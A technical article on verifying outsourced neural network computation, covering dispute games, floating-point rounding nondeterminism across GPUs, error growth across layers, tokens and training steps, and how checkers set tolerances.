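# Tolerance-based dispute resolution for nondeterministic machine learning computation

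## Outsourced computation, rounding error and the failure of exact comparison

Tolerance-based dispute resolution is a family of methods for checking a neural network computation that one party has run for another. A checker repeats all or part of the work and compares the results. Two honest runs of the same network on the same input often differ in the last digits, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on how each machine arranges the arithmetic. The methods therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference the checker will accept as honest. Some also include a procedure for deciding who is at fault when a difference exceeds the tolerance. The methods build on older protocols that compare results exactly, and most date from 2025 and 2026.

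### Providers and what they can save

Few people who use large neural networks own the hardware to run them, so they send their inputs to a provider, which runs the computation and returns the result. The result seldom reveals how it was produced, so a provider can often cut its costs without the customer noticing. It can serve a smaller model than the one the customer pays for, or quantize the model, which means running it with fewer bits per number to save memory and time. It can also skip some of the network's layers, the successive stages that process the input, and answer from an intermediate one. In a training job, the provider adjusts the network's weights (its stored parameters) over many steps, and it can stop early. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lazy server that trains for less time than it claims and returns an approximate result.

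Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that relays, services that resell access to language models, can profit by substituting a cheaper model while charging the advertised model's rate, and that they have historically run little risk of detection. How often this happens is hard to measure from outside. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to probing questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the identity test is probabilistic, so a failure supports the suspicion of a swap without proving it, and that an unstable service can also give bad answers.

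Someone who holds the model's weights can check a result more directly by running the same input through the same model. The provider could instead attach a cryptographic proof of correct execution, which the customer can verify with little computation. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original run, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Rerunning the model takes about as much computation as the original run, or less.

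### Commitments, dispute games and spot checks

A verifier is anyone who reruns all or part of the computation to check the provider's result. A verifier who formally disputes the result becomes a challenger, and a referee decides the dispute while doing very little computation. The referee may be the customer, who lacks the hardware to run the model, or a program on a blockchain, where every operation is expensive. In either case, the referee cannot settle the dispute by rerunning the model.

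Deciding a dispute can take little computation because the provider publishes a commitment, a short hash, in advance. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so a provider who has published the hash of some data cannot swap the data later without someone noticing. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated hash. To commit to many pieces of data at once, providers use a Merkle tree. They hash each piece, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one hash, the root, remains.

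The ordinary dispute game works on such commitments. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* how a weak client who hires several servers can determine the right answer as long as at least one is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2019) independently arrived at essentially the same game in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*.

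Suppose the provider and the challenger run an eight-step computation from the same input. Each records the state after every step and commits to the hashes, and their final hashes differ. The referee first compares the hashes for step 4. They match, so the disagreement arose in steps 5 to 8. The hashes for step 6 differ, but those for step 5 match, so at least one party must have got step 6 wrong. The referee obtains the agreed state after step 5, checks it against its hash, carries out step 6 and checks whose hash the result reproduces.

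Each comparison halves the disputed range of steps, so the search takes three comparisons for eight steps and twenty for a million. A cheater cannot steer the search away from an error, because the parties always agree at the start of the remaining range and disagree at its end.

A whole training step of a neural network is still too much work for the referee, so Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute twice, first to one training step and then to one operator within it. An operator is a single operation on whole arrays of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax (the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities). Computing one operator takes the referee about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues also drop the halving. There are fewer than 100 checkpoints to compare, so it is quicker for both sides to send all their hashes in one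 round.

The guarantee holds only if someone honest is checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought they could not assume this in a network where everyone acts for gain, so they added a system of incentives. Many later designs also use incentives, requiring a deposit that the provider forfeits if it loses a dispute.

Having a second party repeat every job doubles the computation. A spot check avoids most of the extra work because the verifier reruns only a randomly chosen part. That part is chosen after the provider has committed to all of the work, since a provider who knew the choice beforehand could do that part honestly and fake the rest. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes this method for training. The provider commits to a series of checkpoints, a blockchain picks one interval at random, and the verifier repeats only that interval. A provider who fakes one interval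 in ten escapes a single check nine times out of ten, so the penalty must be more than nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable.

All of this presupposes that two honest parties who carry out the same step get the same bits.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of a sum

Neural networks compute mostly with floating-point numbers, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, gives the general form:

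(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand

The exponent bits set the range of sizes that a format covers. The significand bits hold the leading digits and set how finely the format divides that range. When the exact result of an operation falls between two numbers that the format can represent, the hardware rounds to one of them. If fl(x + y) stands for the computed sum, then

fl(x + y) = (x + y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

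and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication and division. The bound u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of a single rounding. For a format with p significant bits and rounding to the nearest number, u is 2⁻ᵖ. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) lists the exact values for fp32 and bf16, and Carson gives approximate ones for the rest.

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits (p) | Unit roundoff (u) |
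|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 |
| fp16 | 16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 |
| fp8 (e4m3) | 8 | 4 | 2⁻⁴ ≈ 0.06 |
| fp8 (e5m2) | 8 | 3 | 2⁻³ ≈ 0.1 |

Google designed bf16 for neural networks, which tolerate low precision better than a narrow range. Higham (2020) explains in *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* that bf16 keeps the exponent bits of fp32 but cuts the significand from 24 bits to 8, which leaves about three decimal digits of precision. The two fp8 formats use even fewer bits and divide them differently between exponent and significand. According to Carson's figures, fp8 arithmetic runs up to twice as fast as bf16 on Nvidia's H100 chip, so a provider who has agreed to use bf16 has a reason to use fp8 instead.

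Because the hardware rounds after every operation, the sum of three numbers can depend on which two it adds first. With eight significant bits, the bf16 numbers between 256 and 512 lie 2 apart, so the format has no 257. The exact sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties, round to nearest even, picks the neighbour whose last significand bit is 0. That is 256. Hence:

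(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Both calculations follow the rounding rule at every operation, but their results differ by almost 1%. The gaps between adjacent bf16 numbers widen as the numbers grow. Higham notes, for example, that 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive bf16 numbers.

Chips can reduce these differences but don't remove them. Intel's bf16 unit, for instance, multiplies bf16 numbers but adds the products in fp32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives different results in both formats, while 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 give two results in bf16 and only one in fp32. Longer sums have more possible orders. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers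 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. A matrix multiplication in a large network adds thousands of products for every number it outputs.

### Why honest runs add in different orders

Neural networks usually run on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of small calculations in parallel. When language models answer requests, their numerical results vary because of changes in the conditions surrounding the computation. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that the order of a sum depends on which parallel thread runs first, but Thinking Machines shows that this is mostly wrong for these models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical bits every time, and a model's ordinary pass from input to output has no operator whose result depends on thread order. Training is different because one common operation in the backward pass, which computes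 how to adjust the weights, often does depend on thread order.

One of these is the batch size, the number of requests that a server handles together. When a batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel (the program that carries out an operator on the GPU) may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results afterwards. Batch size varies with the load on the server, so one customer's numerical results depend on how many other customers are using it at the time.

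Kernel choice matters too, because software libraries hold many kernels for the same operator and pick the one predicted to be fastest for the chip and matrix shapes. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran one such automatic search on three Nvidia GPU types, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because noise in the timing measurements changes the ranking of near-equal candidates.

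GPU type would affect the results even if every library chose the same kernel. The tensor cores, the circuits that do most matrix arithmetic on Nvidia chips, round internally in ways that differ between generations and that Nvidia does not document. Cooper and colleagues ran seven kinds of standard fp32 matrix product on the three GPU types with identical inputs, and none gave the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

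A model too large or too slow for one GPU runs on several, each of which computes part of a sum, so the number of GPUs also changes how the additions are grouped. Yuan and colleagues varied GPU type, GPU count and batch size across 12 configurations. All runs used greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of sampling at random. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations in bf16 but did not vary in fp32.

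The verifier can also introduce rounding differences. Generating text token by token (decoding) is slow, but a verifier who already has the finished text can process all of it in one parallel pass (prefill). Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. The mathematics is the same, but the matrices have different shapes, so the kernels may add numbers in a different order.

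Thinking Machines measured this nondeterminism by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that fix the order of every sum regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but these kernels run more slowly and do not by themselves make different GPU types produce the same output.

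### Two honest parties in a dispute

Suppose an honest provider runs the eight-step computation on an A100 and an honest verifier reruns it on an H100. Step 1 contains a large matrix multiplication, and the two machines add in different orders, so the states after it differ in a few low-order bits. A hash doesn't show how close two inputs were, so the two hashes for step 1 differ as much as if the provider had run another model. The same is true of every later step.

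The referee compares the hashes for step 4, then step 2, then step 1, and none match. It reruns step 1 from the shared input. If its machine works like the verifier's, the result matches the verifier's hash, and the provider loses its deposit even though it did the work honestly. If the referee uses a third type of GPU, its result may match neither party's. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to use the game for training runs and concluded in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that nondeterminism causes it "to always fail".

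Real fraud goes undetected in the same way. A provider who skipped step 6 would end up in the same dispute over step 1, where its work was honest, and the referee would never check step 6.

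## How small numerical differences grow across layers, tokens and training steps

A checker who cannot compare hashes can compare the numbers and allow for small differences. Later steps determine how small those differences stay. In the eight-step example, the A100 and the H100 start step 2 with slightly different inputs, so their results could differ after that step even if both machines rounded identically from then on.

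### Fresh and inherited error

The difference after any step therefore has two parts. Fresh error comes from the rounding within that step. Inherited error comes from differences already present in the step's inputs, which the step may enlarge or shrink. For a basic operation f with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, bound the two parts approximately as follows:

inherited error ≤ |∂f/∂x₁|·ε₁ + |∂f/∂x₂|·ε₂ + …

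fresh error ≤ u·|f|

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors in the inputs, and each partial derivative measures how strongly the output responds to that input. The exponential function is its own derivative, so an error of 0.001 in z becomes an error of about 0.02 in e^z when z is 3, but only 0.00005 when z is −3. The fresh error from computing e^z in fp32 is about a millionth when z is 3, so most of the total error is inherited from z. Softmax subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, so z is never positive and the exponential never enlarges an error in it.

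A simple recurrence shows what can happen over many steps. Let e(t) be the difference after t steps, L the factor by which one step multiplies an inherited difference, and d the fresh error of each step. Then

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + d,

and if the two runs start from the same state, so that e(0) = 0,

e(t) = d·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000 steps if d = 0.00000006 |
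|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5d | 10d | 10d | 0.0000006 |
| 1 | 10d | 100d | 1,000d | 0.00006 |
| 1.01 | 10.5d | 170d | about 2.1 million d | 0.12 |

With L = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the error carried over from the previous step, and the total settles at d/(1 − L), or 10d. With L = 1, the new errors add up and the total grows linearly. With L = 1.01, the carried-over error also grows by 1% at each step, so the total grows exponentially. The last column sets d to the unit roundoff of fp32. After ten steps, the totals for L = 1 and L = 1.01 are still almost equal, so a short test can easily miss the difference between linear and exponential growth.

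In a real network, L and d vary from step to step, and some fresh errors are positive while others are negative. If the signs were random, the total for L = 1 after 1,000 steps would be nearer 32d (the square root of 1,000, times d) than 1,000d. A checker that reruns everything from the beginning faces the accumulated error e(t), but it can reduce this to d by rerunning a single step from the provider's recorded input.

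### Layers

Yao and colleagues measured how differences change with depth in two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and an image classifier, ResNet-152. They ran each network in fp32 on different GPU types with the same input and compared the output of every operator. The average difference stayed essentially flat from the first operator to the last, typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, with spikes at individual operators.

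The GPUs shared the model's input, and nothing in the described procedure reset the inputs of later operators, so the measured differences should include inherited error. The networks that Yao and colleagues evaluated have 1,000 to 5,000 operators. If each operator had passed on its inherited error in full and added its own, the difference would have grown roughly thirtyfold even with random signs. The curve is flat instead, which suggests that L is below 1 on average, at least for these networks in fp32. That average should be used with care because of the spikes, since a tolerance that suits most operators may be too tight for a few.

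*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that error does rise with depth. Its system, AFTUNE, divides a network into blocks of consecutive layers and records the activations at the boundaries. AFTUNE checks a block by recomputing its output from the recorded input in a sealed-off area of a processor, where the provider cannot tamper with the computation. The more layers a block contained, the further the recomputed activations were from the recorded ones.

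Both findings can be true because the measurements start at different points. AFTUNE resets the inherited error to zero at the start of every block. With L = 0.9, the difference would then be d after one layer, 3.4d after four and 8.1d after sixteen, before levelling off at 10d. A replay of a few layers covers only the layers where the difference is still growing quickly, whereas most of a whole-network profile covers layers where it has nearly levelled off. The two groups also used different metrics. Yao and colleagues averaged the differences at each operator, and Jin and colleagues divided the length of the whole difference vector by the length of the recorded activations.

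Precision affected the error more than depth did. In AFTUNE's inference tests, the error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller in fp32 than in bf16. The unit roundoffs of the two formats differ by a factor of 65,536, which is nearly five orders of magnitude. The measured gap may be smaller because hardware often adds bf16 products in fp32.

### Tokens

When a language model generates text, errors can also pass from one token to later ones. Each attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token it has processed, in a memory called the KV cache. To process the next token, the layer compares it with the stored keys and uses the result to weight the stored values. An error in a stored vector can therefore affect every later token.

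In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 2,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, running in bf16. They generated each answer token by token, then processed the finished text in one parallel pass and compared the 128 largest activations at the end of the last layer. Where the exponents matched, they measured the difference between the mantissas (the significand bits). The difference grew only moderately with token position, which they attribute to compounding errors in the KV cache. Both passes processed exactly the same tokens, so differences in the text did not distort the comparison.

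In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found no measurable growth in error across tokens. They decoded requests in batches with five open models in bf16 and compared the keys and values with those from a deterministic reference run, for as long as both runs had produced the same tokens. In the deepest layer, the typical change in the key error was at most 0.007 per token, up or down. However, a drift of that size could add 0.7 within 100 tokens, which is large compared with the average key error in that layer of between 0.4 and 1.4 across the models. The result rules out runaway growth but is compatible with the moderate growth in TOPLOC.

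Cancellation makes relative differences larger in small activations than in large ones. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, carries a running vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. Suppose two honest bf16 runs hold 1.0078125 and 1 at the same place in this vector, which are adjacent bf16 numbers less than 1% apart. If the next layer adds −1 in both runs, the results are 0.0078125 and 0. The addition introduces no new error and leaves the absolute difference unchanged, but any percentage tolerance that is reasonable for large activations would reject the results because one is zero and the other is not.

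Ong and colleagues trace most bf16 errors in transformers to values that are zero in one run but not in the other. They compared the exponents of activations between runs at the 2,048th generated token of each answer. The exponents matched exactly for 99.2% of the 64 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096. About 16,000 of the 8.2 million exponents differed by 100 or more, as happens when a value is zero in only one run. Only 6 of those were in the larger half of the activations.

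### Near-ties in token choice and expert routing

Small numerical differences change activations gradually, but they can abruptly change which token a model chooses. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two bf16 runs produced the same text until one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Under greedy decoding, the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", so the two runs were processing different texts from then on.

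Models calculate these probabilities from scores called logits. The first run's percentages correspond to logits about 0.125 apart. Adjacent bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step could have made them equal. More generally, if no logit differs by more than ε between two runs, two tokens can change order only if their logits in one run are at most 2ε apart, because the higher logit can fall by ε while the lower one rises by ε.

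Chu and colleagues measured how often the chosen token flips when a server decodes a request in a batch. They counted only positions before the first disagreement, because later mismatches may result only from the text already being different. The table shows the range of flip rates across two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems. It also shows the factor by which errors in the last layer's keys and values jumped at the first flip.

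| Model | Positions that flip | Jump in key error | Jump in value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36–0.59% | 60× | 82× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32–0.51% | 41× | 44× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67–1.27% | 12× | 17× |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47–0.84% | 28× | 30× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.02–1.16% | 23× | 39× |

Rates this low still affect most long answers. At 0.48% per position, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the mathematics sets, half of all answers would diverge within about 144 tokens if the risk were constant. A tolerance for rounding error does not help after a flip, because the two runs have processed different tokens and their activations no longer differ only through rounding. A verifier can avoid this by feeding the provider's tokens to its own copy of the model, as in TOPLOC, but it must then decide whether each token was a plausible choice.

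In the same traces, the largest key errors peaked near the middle of the network, while the largest value errors were 2.6 to 16.4 times as big in the last layer as in the first. Chu and colleagues suggest that the patterns differ because keys only affect the attention scores, whereas value errors flow into the residual stream. The largest key errors ran into the tens, far above the level before a flip, so they must come from positions where the two runs had already chosen different tokens. These figures therefore do not contradict the flat profile in TAO.

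Most flips were between tokens with close scores. In the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the alternative was always among the three highest-scoring tokens. In the DeepSeek model, which writes out long chains of reasoning, the alternative was outside the top 50 in about 10% of flips, which a near-tie does not explain.

It was also hard to predict how small a token's lead had to be for a flip to be possible. On calibration prompts, the logits of Llama-3.1-8B shifted by at most 0.91, which implies that only leads up to about 1.8 are at risk. Chu and colleagues then reran only the positions with leads below a cutoff and corrected any flips. Some answers still diverged with a cutoff of 2.0, and all of them matched the reference only when the cutoff was raised to 4.0. Some rare, larger shifts probably did not appear on the calibration prompts.

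Small numerical differences have more chances to change the output when an answer is long. Yuan and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek model on 500 mathematics problems in their 12 hardware and batch configurations. Over 90% of the answers diverged in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. Even so, the model's accuracy on these problems had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point in bf16. On harder competition problems, the length of its answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in bf16 and did not vary in fp32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the bf16 figure was 211 tokens.

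Mixture-of-experts models make similar choices inside their layers. Such a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last selected place, two honest runs can send the same token through different weights. The activations then differ sharply between the runs, even while the visible text is still identical. Chu and colleagues tested only dense models, which have no router, so their measurements do not cover this effect.

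Yao and colleagues suggest that the parties commit in advance to a rule for breaking near-ties, such as always taking the option that comes first in a fixed order. But the rule needs a cutoff for what counts as a near-tie. If the cutoff is a lead of 0.1, two honest runs with leads of 0.099 and 0.101 can still choose different options.

### Training steps

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the rounding. Two GPU types with the same seed compute slightly different gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), so their weights can differ after the first update. Each GPU then computes its second gradient from different weights. This is why the ordinary dispute game fails for training, as Srivastava and colleagues found.

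For the simplest training method, gradient descent, the recurrence gives an idea of what follows. Each step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η from the weights. Along a direction in which the loss (the measure of the network's error) has curvature h, a small difference between two runs changes approximately as

e(t+1) = (1 − ηh)·e(t) + d.

If the loss curves upwards, as in a valley, and the learning rate is not too high, L is below 1 and the runs draw together, but if the loss curves downwards, as on a ridge, L is above 1 and they separate. With ηh = −0.01, L is 1.01, and after a thousand steps the difference between the runs is about two million times the fresh error added at each step.

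In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive training is to small changes. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, up to a chosen point, made two copies and changed one slightly. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order with deterministic arithmetic, so the change was the only source of divergence. After training, they measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A large rise, which they call a barrier, means that the copies ended up in different valleys of the loss landscape.

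Changing even a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes as large as about 10% of the scale of the initial weights left any barrier. Matching up the copies' neurons did not lower the barriers, so the copies were not simply the same network with its neurons in a different order. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in the learning rate both reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they did not remove it.

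These experiments used deliberate perturbations, so they do not measure the effect of changing GPUs. Rounding differences are often smaller than these perturbations, but they can affect many weights, and they recur at every step. Honest training runs that start from random weights will probably diverge, but these experiments do not show how far.

Under the recurrence with a constant L above 1, the distance between the copies should grow exponentially and stay proportional to the original change. But Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in the distance or the barriers, and the curves for perturbations of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. A large distance between two final sets of weights is therefore poor evidence that someone made a large change during training.

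Fine-tuning, in which a provider continues to train an existing model on new data, is generally more stable than training from scratch because the starting weights are no longer random. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable in image classifiers, but its effect was less predictable in language models. The most heavily pre-trained version of BERT had the largest barriers on two of the language tasks they tried, and longer pre-training could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems.

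A checker can limit how much numerical differences grow by replaying only a short block of training from recorded weights. Jin and colleagues did this for bf16 fine-tuning, with the original run on GPUs and the replay on a CPU. The error in the recomputed weights rose with the number of layers and the number of training steps in the block, but remained small in every configuration they tested.

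## Setting the tolerance: worst-case bounds and measured error ranges

Replaying a short stretch of work keeps the differences between honest results small, but the checker still has to decide how large a difference to accept. If the tolerance is too tight, honest providers lose their deposits, and if it is too loose, providers can pass the check with a computation that takes less compute. A checker can derive the tolerance from the rules of rounding or set it by measuring how much honest results differ between machines in practice. TAO does both, and for language models the two tolerances often differ by a factor of several hundred.

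### Acceptance regions

The acceptance region is the set of outputs that the checker accepts for a given step and input. Under exact comparison, it contains a single output. If the checker computes the value r and allows a tolerance τ, the region contains every number from r − τ to r + τ.

A verifier accepts any result within a tolerance τ of its own, so matching is not transitive. Suppose τ is 0.01 and three runs give A = 1.000, B = 1.008 and C = 1.016. A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Hash matching is transitive, because two hashes that both equal a third also equal each other. With a tolerance, an honest provider may pass with one honest verifier and fail with another.

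One remedy is to use the same reference value in every comparison. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, tests GPU kernels against a reference in fp64, a format with 53 significant bits whose rounding errors are negligible here. These tests don't involve cheating, but they also have to separate honest error from faults. Testers usually compare a kernel with PyTorch's result in the same low-precision format, which can be an inaccurate reference value. For one bf16 gradient, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and the fp64 reference was about 0.00146491, while PyTorch's bf16 result was 0.0018158. PyTorch's default tolerances flagged the kernel's result, although it was more accurate than PyTorch's. They flagged 24% of correct runs in one kernel library.

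An acceptance region need not be symmetric either. Near 509, adjacent bf16 numbers are 2 apart, so a correct kernel rounds 509.5 to 510, while a faulty one that truncates returns 508. A tolerance of one unit roundoff, about 0.4%, accepts both. Shi's method also computes which stored values correct rounding could have produced. If the value before rounding is known to within 0.05, only 510 qualifies.

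Shi points out that even a perfect region cannot catch every faulty computation. If a faulty computation produces an output that a correct one could also have produced from the same input, any check that accepts all correct outputs must accept that output. A tighter tolerance does not help, so the checker needs other inputs or more of the intermediate values.

### Measuring the difference between two arrays

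Most operators output thousands of numbers, so the checker also has to choose how to combine their differences. The per-element test used in most software accepts an output o if, for every element,

|o − r| ≤ a + b·|r|.

PyTorch's defaults for bf16 are a = 0.00001 and b = 0.016. The fixed part a keeps the test usable near zero. AFTUNE uses the relative L2 distance, which is the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the recorded vector. TAO uses a percentile profile. It sorts the element differences by size and compares the values at the 1st, 5th, 10th and higher percentiles, up to the 99th and the maximum, with a limit for each.

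The measures can disagree. Take 4,096 activations that should all equal 1, and compare one large error with many small ones.

| Measure | One activation off by 0.5 | All activations off by 1/128 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest element difference | 0.5 | 0.0078 |
| Relative L2 distance | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| Median difference | 0 | 0.0078 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0.0078 |

The L2 distance does not distinguish the two cases. A limit of 0.01 on the largest difference would reject the single error but accept the widespread one. The percentile profile distinguishes them, and it works even when the array's shape changes from input to input, which is why Yao and colleagues chose it. But it discards the position of each error. It also has no test point between the 99th percentile and the maximum, so about 40 of the 4,096 differences could all equal the largest permitted value.

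### Bounds from the rules of rounding

A matrix multiplication computes each output number as a sum of n products. Suppose a kernel adds the terms x₁, x₂ and so on one at a time. Each addition rounds once, so the running total after k terms is

ŝₖ = (ŝₖ₋₁ + xₖ)(1 + δₖ), with |δₖ| ≤ u.

Every term therefore picks up a factor (1 + δ) at each addition it passes through, plus one from the rounding of the product itself. That makes at most n roundings per term. A product of n such factors differs from 1 by at most

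γ = nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu < 1,

and so the computed sum ŝ differs from the exact sum s by

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ·(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

This worst-case bound holds for every order of addition. If a kernel adds 4,096 terms in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, each term goes through only 12 additions. But the order the provider's machine used is unknown, so the checker has to allow for the longest possible chain of additions.

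If the rounding errors behave like independent random errors with mean zero, they partly cancel, and the factor becomes approximately λu√n, where λ sets the confidence. Yao and colleagues use λ = 4, which by their formula gives a confidence of 99.93%.

For n = 4,096 in fp32, u is 2⁻²⁴ and the two factors are

worst case: 4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

probabilistic: 4 × 64 × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

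The worst-case and probabilistic bounds are both proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be far larger than the sum itself. If 4,096 terms of size 1 cancel to almost zero, the worst-case bound still allows an error of 1, and the probabilistic bound allows 0.06.

If a kernel also kept the running total in bf16, u would be 2⁻⁸ and nu would be 16, so the bound, which requires nu < 1, would not apply. Shi uses a variant that stays finite, but here it permits an error of about 140 million times the sum of the terms' absolute values. Sums accumulated in bf16 can in fact be badly wrong. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in sequence stops at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding in fp32 avoids this, but the final rounding to bf16 can still change the result by 0.4%, which is 16 times the worst-case factor for the whole fp32 sum.

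The probabilistic bound's 99.93% confidence applies to each output number separately, so in an array of a million numbers, about 670 honestly computed ones could fall outside the bound. Shi instead fixes the chance of any false alarm in a whole kernel call at one in a million, which for a million outputs raises λ to about 7.7 and nearly doubles the tolerance. Shi also quotes the original theorem with a failure probability n times as large as in TAO's formula. With λ = 4 and n = 4,096, that version would guarantee nothing, but later proofs avoid the extra factor by bounding the total error directly.

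A deeper objection is that rounding is not random, since the same operation on the same numbers always gives the same error. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, acknowledge this objection but derive bounds that grow with √n, one of them without assuming independence. The √n estimate usually describes real errors well, but it fails when errors repeat. Shi gives the example of rounding 1 + 3/512 to bf16, multiplying each of 4,096 ones by the rounded value and adding the products. The rounding error of 1/512 enters the sum 4,096 times, for a total error of exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent gives a tolerance of only 1.42, which would reject every honest run.

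### TAO's bound for a softmax

Most operators combine several kinds of arithmetic, so Yao and colleagues wrote a template for each of the common ones. The template applies the bounds on fresh and inherited error to each step in turn and keeps a running error bound ε for every intermediate value. For a softmax over scores x with largest score m, it runs as follows, where γ is the factor for the sum:

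z = x − m, with ε_z = u(|x| + |m|)

e = exp(z), with ε_e = e·ε_z + 2u·e

S = sum of all e, with ε_S = γ·S + (1 + γ)·(sum of all ε_e)

y = e/S, with ε_y = ε_e/S + e·ε_S/S² + u·y

The 2u in the second line is the chip maker's stated error for the exponential function. Suppose there are 4,096 scores, all equal to 20. The subtraction contributes 40u, and the exponential adds 2u, for a total of 42u. With the probabilistic factor of 256u, the relative error bound for the sum is 256u + 42u = 298u. The division combines the errors of e and S and adds one rounding error, for a total of 42u + 298u + u = 341u, or 0.002%. With the worst-case factor, the total would be about 4,180u.

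In an honest run of this example, every z is 0, every exponential is 1, the sum is 4,096 and each output is 1/4,096. Fp32 can store all of these values exactly, so the run has no error. The template still allows an error of 341u because it assumes that every step introduces an error and that all the errors push the result in the same direction.

TAO uses these bounds only for single operators, because carrying them through a whole network would make them too loose to be useful. The bounds also limit how far a result can be from the exact value, whereas TAO compares the provider's output with a reference run in fp32. Two honest fp32 runs can err in opposite directions and differ by up to twice the bound, but TAO allows a difference of only one bound. In practice this should rarely matter, because the errors in honest runs are usually far below the bound.

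### Thresholds measured on real machines

In floating-point arithmetic, the tolerance must be high enough that fault-free hardware does not exceed it too often. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which deals with error detection in bf16 matrix products, contrasts this with methods based on how much error a model can absorb, for example until its accuracy falls by 0.5%. Such methods may suit a search for faulty chips, but they would not suit a dispute with a provider, because a cheaper model that is almost as accurate would pass.

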